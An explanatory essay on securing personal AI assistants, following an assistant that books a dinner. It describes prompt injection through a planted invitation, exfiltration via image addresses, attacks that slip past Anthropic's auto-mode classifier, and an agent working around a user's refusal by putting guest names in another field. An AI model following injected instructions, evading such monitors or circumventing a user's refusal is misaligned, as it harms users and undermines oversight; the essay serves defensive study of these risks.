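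Computer commands are harder to display usefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command allows whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would list the files the command will change, though software can't always work this out in advance.

Finally, the agent must not be able to press the approval button itself. This matters most for an assistant that operates the screen, since it could tap the button like any other. Android therefore keeps its session dialog off the assistant's virtual display. A fingerprint check would also work, because a model can't supply a fingerprint.

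### The cost of asking at every step

Suppose the dinner takes 30 steps. The assistant could ask at each of them, or only before it pays or sends data out.

| Kind of step | Steps | Prompts if every step asks | Prompts for payments and outgoing data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar, web pages and Lume's replies | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Sending a message to Lume | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Paying the deposit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
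| Changing the calendar | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 4 |

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 7.9 seconds on each. At that speed, Ines would need:

```
30 prompts × 7.9 s = 237 s
 4 prompts × 7.9 s =  32 s
```

Ines might be able to book the table herself in less than four minutes. To approve each action, she would also have to stay near the phone for the whole errand, and the four minutes don't include that time.

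The shorter design still allows some harm. The assistant could delete Ines's other appointments or enter the dinner under the wrong day, because calendar changes don't trigger a prompt. It could also read all her email, although it would have to ask before sending any of it on. Adding deletions to the list would create no extra prompts on a normal evening, since booking a dinner doesn't involve any, and a prompt about a deletion would stand out.

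Opening a web address can also count as "sending data out", because the address can carry private data to the site, as the image address did in EchoLeak. A strict designer would have to count many of the 24 reading steps as sending, or limit the assistant to a few permitted sites.

Asking at every step covers all of these cases on paper. Ines would then have to spot the one bad request among 30.

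### How carefully people read the prompts

Most of the approval figures come from software developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because they read plans more closely than commands or because plans are wrong more often.

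Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. In each session, it replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

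Many developers turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through without a prompt, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

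Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to decide whether to approve each action, based on a plain-language description. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, 35% let it read recent bank transactions, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

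These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. That may be because they saw plain descriptions instead of commands, answered only 18 prompts, and had many bad requests to find. An attack on Ines's phone would be rare, as it was in Anthropic's experiment, so the lower figure may better predict whether she would notice one. Yan's study used no real money or accounts, and some approvals weren't clearly mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call to the airport.

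### Replacing questions with limits

If a sandbox makes a group of actions safe enough, the assistant can take them without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same cut would leave Ines with about five of her 30 prompts. But that figure comes from coding work, much of which can stay inside one folder, whereas booking a dinner depends on contact with others.

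Users could also set rules in advance. A second group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who were asked about every action.

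The main reason was that participants postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when prompted. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked nothing that the day's tasks needed, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". Yan's data can't show why these participants approved more than the first group did. They rated their control highly, and their ratings were not reliably different from those of the other groups.

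*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) aims to have software decide for the user, and surveyed people with invented scenarios to learn what influences their choices. Past approvals may be a poor basis for these decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. If Ines taps "yes" all week because she is busy, software that learns from her taps could treat them as a sign that she trusts the assistant.

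### A policy for each task

Conseca, a Google prototype, has a language model write a new set of rules for every task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a process that would handle the dinner like this.

1. The policy model receives Ines's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer has decided to trust, such as today's date. It never sees the stranger's invitation.
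2. It writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can read. Ines could review these before the errand starts.
3. Ordinary code checks each of the assistant's tool calls against the rules.
4. If a rule forbids a call, the code refuses it and gives the assistant the reason, so that the assistant can try something else.

The rules for the dinner might be:

```
pay:           allowed if payee = Lume and amount <= 40
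add_event:     allowed if date = Friday
delete_event:  never allowed
```

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks with files and email. Without any policy, the agent completed 14.0 of them on average. With Conseca it completed 12.0, about the same as with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion (12.2). With a fixed policy that banned all changes, it completed none. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. These are early results with one planted email and an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

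Some tasks failed because the agent kept trying optional steps that the policy refused. Like FIDES, Conseca has trouble when Ines tells the assistant to follow the instructions in Lume's confirmation, because the policy model hasn't seen those instructions. Writing a policy can also take several seconds. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) avoids that delay by having developers prepare each app's policies in advance.

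### Rules that change during the errand

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the rules as the agent learns more. Before a revision takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If every tool call that the new rules allow was already allowed, the revision is a narrowing:

```
allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old)
```

A narrowing takes effect automatically. If the new rules would allow anything extra, the revision is an expansion and needs approval. For the dinner, the sequence could be:

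- From Ines's request, the model writes rules that let the assistant message Lume and pay it up to 40 euros.
- Lume's reply sets the deposit at 40 euros, and the model proposes to allow only that exact sum. This is a narrowing, so the code applies it.
- The stranger's invitation fools the model into proposing messages to collect.example. This is an expansion, so the system asks Ines.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of revisions to Progent's rules needed approval. With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, and removed unsuitable rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

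The 1.0% figure comes from a test in which the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the result depended on how well the model wrote and revised the rules under the benchmark's attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules, and that rules written by hand are prone to errors. The solver keeps the rules from loosening unnoticed, but the user still has to refuse bad expansions.

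Like FIDES's labels, Progent's rules depend on tools with clear meanings, so they can't yet protect an agent that taps on a screen.

### Classifiers that approve routine actions

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, a model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default for many subscribers in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, which would extend auto mode to many people who don't write software. Anthropic describes the Claude Code version as follows.

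1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, so a web page can't address it directly and a misled agent can't argue its case.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt.
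4. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case at length and decides again.
5. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic measured these errors:

| Error | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action beyond what the user had authorised (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
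| Missed an attempt to send data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A 0.4% error rate would affect about one in nine 30-step errands if the classifier checked every step and its errors were independent (1 − 0.996³⁰ ≈ 0.11). After such an error, the agent usually only needs to try again. The 17% miss rate is more serious, although it is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if Ines said "sort out Friday", a classifier might let the assistant cancel a doctor's appointment that clashed with the dinner.

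The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 testers did. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this compares people who chose the mode with people who didn't, and it doesn't measure completed tasks.

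### A model that guards a model

The classifier is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, defeated several similar detectors. Hiding web pages from the classifier helps, but a hijacked agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads, so an attacker may be able to influence their wording. Michael and Roesner also criticise automatic reviewers for giving users little insight into their decisions and little control over them.

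Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer in Codex, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. (OpenAI has since updated this reviewer.)

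Both companies' reviewers work best when fixed limits are also in place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for such limits on files, networks and the environment where code runs, instead of relying only on prompts and safeguards inside the model. A 40-euro cap on Ines's payment, for example, would limit her loss from a classifier mistake to that amount.

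Sending the difficult cases to a person doesn't necessarily fix the classifier's mistakes. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions, allowed eight and passed ten to the participants. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

Blocking an action without asking avoids this problem, but the agent will usually look for another way to finish the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that this workaround can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's purpose and not just to one permission. If Ines refuses to let the assistant send Lume her guest list, it might type the guests' names into the special requests field instead. To prevent that, the system has to apply her refusal to the names themselves, as FIDES does with its labels, and not only to the message she rejected.

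## What authentication and sandboxing reveal about the user

Even if Ines's assistant doesn't share the guest list with Lume, it reveals something about her whenever it signs a message. Suppose it uses the same key for everything. On Monday it asks a clinic about a blood test, on Tuesday it contacts a recruitment agency, and on Wednesday it books the table at Lume. Only Lume needs her name, but all three now have the same public key on file. Anyone who obtains all three sets of records can use that key to link Ines's name to the blood test.

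This can happen without the clinic and the restaurant conspiring. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025) point out in the internet standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* that strangers can match records stolen in data breaches at several companies. Companies may also pool their records to build advertising profiles.

A full Agent Card can reveal more about a user than a key does. *SD Agent*, an internet draft (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), objects that A2A's cards show all of an agent's abilities to anyone who looks. This does little harm to a restaurant, but Ines's assistant also needs a card if other agents are to find it, and skills such as "reorder insulin" or "answer letters from the tax office" would reveal information about her health and finances to strangers.

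### A separate key for each recipient

The simplest remedy is to use a different key for each recipient. The phone can store one secret seed and calculate the rest:

```
secret for Lume       = HMAC(seed, "lume.example")
secret for the clinic = HMAC(seed, "clinic.example")
```

Each secret produces its own key pair. Without the seed, nobody can tell that the two public keys belong to the same phone. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, also use a separate key pair for each site.

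Lume can still recognise the assistant when it returns, and block it if Ines keeps missing her bookings. But she could come back with a new key, and Lume couldn't warn other restaurants about her. Lume could require the assistant's maker to vouch for each key. The maker would then know which keys were hers, and would have to withdraw all of them if she lost her phone.

Separate keys also don't help if the messages share another identifier, such as an email address or a card number. The delegation chain described earlier has this weakness. Ines signs the assistant's grant with her own key, so every service that checks the chain sees that key.

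### Showing one claim out of five

Sometimes a service needs a fact that somebody else has confirmed. Lume, for example, might want a verified phone number in case nobody arrives. With an ordinary signed credential, the assistant would have to reveal every field, because removing one invalidates the signature.

The standard by Fett and colleagues solves this with salted hashes. A salt is a random string that the issuer adds to a value before hashing it. The salts and hashes below come from the standard's own example, so the credential belongs to an invented John Doe. Here it has five claims:

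| Claim | Value | Salt | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| given_name | John | 2GLC42sKQveCfGfryNRN9w | jsu9yVul |
| family_name | Doe | eluV5Og3gSNII8EYnsxA_A | TGf4oLbg |
| email | johndoe@example.com | 6Ij7tM-a5iVPGboS5tmvVA | JzYjH4sv |
| phone_number | +1-202-555-0101 | eI8ZWm9QnKPpNPeNenHdhQ | PorFbpKu |
| birthdate | 1940-01-01 | Pc33JM2LchcU_lHggv_ufQ | gbOsI4Ed |

1. For each claim, the issuer puts the salt, name and value in a list, encodes the list in base64url and hashes the result.
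2. It signs a document that contains the five hashes, an expiry date and the holder's public key, but none of the values. It shuffles or sorts the hashes so that their order reveals nothing.
3. It gives the holder the signed document and the five encoded lists.
4. To show only the phone number, John's assistant sends Lume the signed document and one of those lists:

```
["eI8ZWm9QnKPpNPeNenHdhQ", "phone_number", "+1-202-555-0101"]
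```

5. The assistant also signs a hash of what it is sending, together with the time, Lume's name and a nonce. This stops Lume from passing the credential off as its own at another service that requires such a signature.
6. Lume checks both signatures and hashes the encoded list. The result begins with "PorFbpKu" and appears in the signed document, so the issuer must have confirmed this number.

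Lume also receives the other four hashes but can't work out the values behind them, because each hash includes a secret 128-bit salt. Without the salts, a computer could hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century in a fraction of a second. With them, it would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each date.

Nandakumar and Jennings apply the same method to Agent Cards, so that an agent could show its list of skills only to authorised callers. Their examples use the same salt for every field, which the standard forbids. If a developer copied this, the agent would expose its other hidden fields to guessing as soon as it showed one.

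Selective disclosure hides values, but the signed document is still recognisable. If John shows it to Lume and to a clinic, both receive the same five hashes and signature, which they can match even if he discloses no claims. The issuer can prevent this by giving him a batch of credentials, each with new salts, a new key and rounded dates, so he can use a different one for each recipient. The draft on Agent Cards also recommends batches, but it requires a stable agent identifier that every recipient sees, so recipients can still link presentations, contrary to the draft's claim.

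Batches don't protect John from the issuer, which made every copy. If Lume sends the credential to the issuer, the issuer can tell that it is John's. Fett and colleagues warn that a government could require companies to report the credentials they receive. The issuer's name can also reveal something about the user, as when a drug rehabilitation centre issues a vaccination credential.

Checking for revocation can also undo some of the privacy. As with delegation tokens, an online check shows the issuer where John is using his credential. Lume can instead download a list that covers many credentials and look up John's entry itself.

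### Tokens that don't identify the user

The assistant may ask ten restaurants about free tables before booking. None of them needs to know who is asking, but each may want to limit automated requests. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, lets a user prove that she is entitled to make a request without identifying herself. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from abusive traffic, considers how Privacy Pass could work for agents.

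Ines logs in with the company that runs her assistant, which allows her a limited number of tokens, such as 100 an hour. An issuer then signs each token without seeing it, which is called a blind signature. One version uses RSA. The toy example below uses arithmetic modulo 33, and the issuer's public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 7. A real RSA modulus has more than 600 digits.

1. The assistant picks a random token and converts it to a number, *m* = 5.
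2. It picks another random number, *r* = 2, and uses it to hide *m*. It computes *m* × *r*³ = 5 × 8 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 7 to the power of its private exponent and returns 28.
4. The assistant divides by *r* and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
5. When the assistant contacts a restaurant, it sends the token and the signature. The restaurant computes 14³ = 2744, which is 5 modulo 33, as it should be. It also checks that nobody has used this token before.

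Step 4 works because (*m* × *r*³)⁷ = *m*⁷ × *r*²¹, and *r*²¹ equals *r* modulo 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the restaurant sees 5 and 14. Any other token could have produced the same 7 with a suitable *r*, so the two can't match their records even if they cooperate. (They might still match them by timing if the assistant used each token the moment it arrived, so it should collect some in advance.)

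Once Ines chooses Lume, she has to give a name and pay a deposit, and her anonymity there ends. The other nine restaurants never learn that she was looking for a table. In return, they lose some control over abuse:

| What a restaurant may want to do | One stable key | A key per recipient | Privacy Pass tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one assistant's requests | Yes | Until it creates a new key | Only through the total number of tokens issued |
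| Block one assistant | Yes | Until it creates a new key | No |
| Recognise a returning customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warn other restaurants | Yes | No | No |

The issuer can't revoke a single token either. If Ines's assistant misbehaves, a restaurant can refuse that one request, but the assistant can keep using its remaining tokens. Issuing each token also takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, which hardly matters for one dinner reservation but adds up for agents that make thousands of requests.

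Cloudflare describes two proposed successors. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, the assistant can use one credential up to a fixed number of times at each site, and the sites can't link those uses. Anonymous Credit Tokens work like a prepaid card. After each request, the site issues a new credential with one credit fewer. The cryptography hides the balance, because an unusual balance would identify the customer on her next visit. According to Cloudflare's *ACT Demo*, these tokens can be revoked by setting their value to zero.

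Both currently need the issuer's private key to check a credential. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on sites that use Cloudflare, so the design favours companies that already serve much of the web.

According to *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a site that authenticates agents anonymously could still limit each agent's requests and admit only agents that meet certain conditions, such as belonging to a registered company, but it couldn't keep a list of banned agents or audit what a particular agent did. An agent's anonymity also depends on how many others share its attester, the organisation that vouches for it. If an attester has only three customers, a site can narrow each request down to one of those three. The proposal was an early draft with little security analysis, and it expired in October 2026.

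### Records that can help or harm the user

If Lume later denies confirming a table for 20:00, Ines can produce its signed checkout. Her assistant's signed messages give Lume the same kind of proof. If the assistant wrote that one guest won't drink wine because she is pregnant, Lume could prove to anyone that the assistant wrote it, and so could a thief who copied Lume's records. Fett and colleagues warn that a leak of signed personal data is worse than an ordinary leak, because anyone can check that the data is genuine.

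Lume can check who sent a message without being able to prove it to others. The assistant and Lume share a secret key and use it to attach an HMAC to each message. A valid HMAC on a message Lume didn't write shows Lume that the assistant wrote it. But Lume could have calculated the same value, so the HMAC proves nothing to a third party. Cryptographers call this deniability, and it means Ines couldn't prove what Lume had promised her either. A sensible compromise would be to sign the final terms and the payment, and use a shared key for the rest.

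Standards also differ on how long companies should keep such records. Fett and colleagues recommend that issuers and recipients delete signed credentials once they no longer need them, with exceptions for legal audits. Nandakumar and Jennings require the registry that issues Agent Cards to log every card, with the agent's identity and claims. They also recommend passing an interaction ID to the tools an agent uses, so that an investigator can follow a task from one service to the next. This is useful in a company that runs hundreds of agents, but in a personal assistant the ID would link the services that Ines had used separate keys to keep apart.

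A log on the phone avoids much of this, because the other companies don't see it. But Android's planned history of assistant activity covers only the last 24 hours. If the assistant booked the wrong evening on Wednesday and Ines noticed on Friday, the entry would be gone. A longer history would help her, but it would also show more to a jealous partner who knew how to unlock her phone.

### Keeping cloud operators from reading the data

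An assistant that operates apps through the screen needs a model to interpret screenshots, and the best models are often too large to run on a phone. The assistant may therefore send the screenshots to a server, in which case the user's privacy depends on who can read them there.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that are too complex for its devices. It uses remote attestation roughly as follows.

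1. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records a hash of each release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
2. Before the phone sends anything, the server presents a public key and a hardware-signed report with the hash of the software it is running.
3. The phone checks the report against the log. If someone has changed the software to save a copy of Ines's messages, the hash will be different and the phone won't use that server.
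4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. An outside company relays the request to hide the phone's internet address, and a blind-signed token shows that the request comes from a valid device without showing which one.
5. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Steps 4 and 5 protect against different things. Because Apple can't tell whose request is whose, an attacker who takes over one server can't easily direct Ines's requests to that server. Deletion leaves the server with nothing to hand over later. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* contrasts this with OpenAI, which stores chats and had to produce 20 million of them in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times. The essay adds that users of private clouds still have to trust others, including the hardware manufacturer.

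Outsiders can inspect the published software for flaws, but they can't visit every data centre to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip. Most users can't examine the software themselves. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher quoted by Scientific American, still considers publication useful because it lets researchers and regulators test a company's claims.

**Apple's move into Google's data centres.** Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the most demanding work, including agents' use of tools, will run on Google Cloud. The servers there combine Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. They can encrypt data while processing it, so that even a machine's administrator can't read it.

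The move adds three companies whose hardware could contain a flaw. To compensate, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, so a forged report from one of them would not be enough to pass attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't install its own version.

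This is Apple's own account, and the company was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer. Apple promised to publish the software, let researchers test live servers, and give more details later in the year. Scientific American judged in June that the arrangement depended largely on trusting Apple until outsiders could inspect it.

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own processors inside a protected environment, and the phone uses remote attestation to check the servers before sending data. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the system for Google, found a timing flaw that might reveal users' identities under some conditions, though Google rated the flaw low risk. The firm also concluded that the design protected users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided to access it.

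Google lists Private AI Compute among several protections for proactive features, which read data in the background to make suggestions. It says many of its other AI features use the same infrastructure as the rest of its products. Google doesn't specify in its announcement which kind of server receives the screenshots from Gemini's screen automation, so Ines can't assume that they get the stronger protection of Private AI Compute.

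Apple's guarantees have a similar limit. According to Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), they don't apply when an app uses Apple's software to send data to another company's model, and the app's developer should tell users so. If the booking platform builds its own agent on such a model, Ines has to trust the model company's rules for handling data.

### What a private assistant tells others

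Even if all of this works perfectly and nobody at Apple or Google can read Ines's request, the assistant still has to contact somebody to book the table. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, bases his criticism on this in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He accepts that private computing probably keeps the operator from reading requests, but considers the operator a small part of the problem.

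Green also uses a dinner as his example, with an assistant planning a meal for six business contacts. The assistant might search old messages and find that one of the guests, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan pepper. The same messages might reveal that he is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the assistant could send a list of thirty facts about the guests to a search engine or a more powerful public model. This would be efficient, but whoever runs that service would learn things about Mike that had previously stayed on the phone and have nothing to do with choosing a restaurant.

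If the company behind the search engine also designed the assistant, it would have a commercial reason to make the assistant's searches more detailed than necessary. Strangers could use prompt injection to obtain the same data. Green also worries that governments could require assistants to report suspected crimes. He argues that only the assistant's instructions, and perhaps some extra training, separate a helpful assistant from an advertising tool or a spy.

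A reader disputes part of this in an unsourced comment below the post, saying that Siri coordinates requests on the phone, gets general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains, and has no direct access to the public internet. If that's right, Siri's searches would reveal less to outside companies than Green fears. But the commenter can't explain how Siri would then book a restaurant, and suggests that it might use installed apps. Lume or its booking platform would still receive whatever Siri put in the booking.

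In a developer session, Apple addressed the related question of how Siri avoids sharing private context with apps. It pointed to on-device processing, Private Cloud Compute, sandboxing and permissions. These measures limit who processes the data and which apps the assistant can reach but, as Green argued, they don't determine what the assistant writes in a message it has permission to send.

Some technical limits apply to outgoing messages. Green mentions that OpenAI had just introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because a search might carry private data. Information-flow labels are less drastic, since they could let the assistant search while keeping Mike's messages out of the query. But the assistant's maker chooses the labels, so they can't protect users from a maker that wants the data. If the software is published, outsiders have some chance of spotting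 an instruction to report on users, but they would find this behaviour much harder to detect if the maker had trained it into the model.

### Sending only what the task needs

Data minimisation means choosing the smallest set of facts a task requires. AirGapAgent, the 2024 study that invented an alien attack to extract private details, proposed an early design for this. It uses two models, which would divide the work for the dinner as follows.

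1. One model reads Ines's request and her personal data. It selects what a restaurant needs, such as the day, the number of guests, a name and a phone number. It never sees the restaurant's messages.
2. Ordinary code passes only these facts to another model, which talks to Lume.
3. Lume's agent asks for Ines's date of birth because of some invented emergency. The model may well believe the story, but it doesn't have the date.

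In the study's tests, an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it was supposed to withhold. A single manipulative message reduced this to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. Gemini Ultra is now an old model, so these figures mainly show that separating the two jobs helped in 2024.

The design has trouble with unexpected but legitimate questions. If Lume asks about allergies, the model that talks to Lume doesn't have the doctor's letter, so somebody has to decide whether to release that information. Asking Ines is the safest option, but it brings back the interruptions from the previous section. Letting the selecting model read Lume's question would give Lume a way to manipulate it. That model also reads Ines's calendar, so the stranger's invitation might cause it to select too much initially.

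Newer models still have this problem. The ConVerse and Liu results from the first section suggest that models can leave out irrelevant facts when nobody asks for them, but are much worse at refusing a polite request for them. Neither benchmark tested a design like AirGapAgent's, so it isn't clear how much that design would help current models.

An assistant can also avoid sending some facts by doing more of the work on the phone. It could download the menus of every restaurant with a free table on Friday and compare them with the doctor's letter, instead of asking a search engine for restaurants that are safe for a guest with a particular allergy. This takes longer and uses more data, but neither the search engine nor the other restaurants find out about the allergy. Lume's kitchen will still need to know about it before Friday.

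## Who decides which assistants get deep access to a device

Suppose Ines lives in the EU, has an Android phone, and prefers a small company's assistant to Google's Gemini. She can install the small company's assistant like any other app and ask it to recommend a restaurant, but it can't operate a booking app or call that app's functions. Android reserves both abilities for assistants that Google or the phone's maker has authorised, so Ines has to use one of those or book the table herself.

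There is a good security reason to limit which assistants get deep access to a device. An assistant that can read any screen and press any button can book a dinner, but a malicious app with the same permissions could read the user's messages and approve a bank transfer. Google and the phone makers decide which programs to trust on Android, and Apple decides on iPhones. Google and Apple also offer their own assistants, so when either refuses a rival on security grounds, it also protects its own product. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

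### The European decision on Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies the same access to its operating system's features as its own services have. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

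On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, set out what this means for AI assistants on Android. The measures are legally binding but don't include a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignores them, the Commission can open a separate case. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* puts the maximum fine at 10% of annual global revenue, or 20% for repeated infringements.

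The decision covers eleven features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes one by one. Google may require certification for five of them but not for the other six:

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Start when Ines holds the button down | No |
| Wake word | Start when she says its name, even with the screen off | No |
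| Ambient data | Continuously receive input from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors | No |
| Built-in models | Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| Its own models | Run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while she uses another app | No |
| Stored app data | Search data from many apps in one place, if those apps share it | Yes |
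| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without a request, based on what she is doing | Yes |
| Structured app actions | Call functions such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps on a virtual display | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, control media and handle notifications | Yes |

The structured actions cover several of Google's own apps. The Hacker News, which examined the published measures, reports that a certified assistant could draft emails in Gmail, manage events in Google Calendar, send text messages, and place calls. Ines's preferred assistant could then check that Friday is free, book the table, and text her guests.

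Google has to provide all this free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones. It can't limit access to the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a new function to one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. The changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027, except for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, which is due in Android 19, by 1 August 2028.

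Developers of other apps will also decide some of what assistants can access. From August 2027, a rival assistant may be able to open a bank's app on a virtual display and read what it shows, but the bank will be able to hide sensitive parts of the screen. Google may also let developers block automation completely in parts of an app, but the decision doesn't require it to.

### How certification will work

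The Commission's draft of April 2026 allowed only neutral third parties to carry out checks, and only on apps in Google's Play Store. Google itself couldn't certify anyone. After Google and others objected, the Commission added a certification programme for the five restricted features. The assistant Ines prefers would go through this programme.

1. Google writes the terms. It has to publish a draft by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and the final version by 1 May 2027.
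2. Google decides which outside firms may examine assistants as Trusted Certification Authorities. Its conditions for these firms have to be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it must clear any change with the Commission two months in advance.
3. From 1 May 2027, the assistant's maker can apply to Google or to one of the authorities.
4. The examiner checks whether the assistant confirms sensitive or irreversible actions with the user, limits accidental disclosure of data, meets basic standards of app security, and resists attacks that would override what the user wants. Google needs the Commission's agreement to add other tests, and Gemini has to meet the same conditions.
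5. The maker receives a decision within four weeks. If an authority approves the assistant, Google has to accept this without adding conditions of its own.
6. Ines installs the assistant and chooses which features it may use.

A maker that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May 2027, about two months before the final deadline for the features.

Accounts differ on who can revoke an assistant's certification. According to The Hacker News, Google can never revoke a certification that an authority has issued, though it can revoke the authority's approval. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, describes Google as in charge of revoking any certification. The Hacker News is probably right, since Google complains about losing this power.

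Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause severe and immediate harm. Google must give this evidence to the Commission and the certification authorities, and if the assistant's maker appeals, it gets an answer within a month. If an assistant were secretly sending guest lists to fraudsters, Google could probably suspend it. It is less clear whether Google could suspend an assistant because researchers had found a serious flaw that nobody had yet exploited, since a flaw isn't obviously a "practice".

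Ines can also skip certification, because paragraph 135 of the measures requires Google to let users give an uncertified assistant access to the restricted features. The choice applies to one assistant on one device, and Google may not hide it in the developer settings. This lets a hobbyist use an assistant she built herself, and it prevents Google from using certification to shut out a rival completely. However, a scammer could also ask a user to grant this access to a malicious assistant.

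### The argument for equal access

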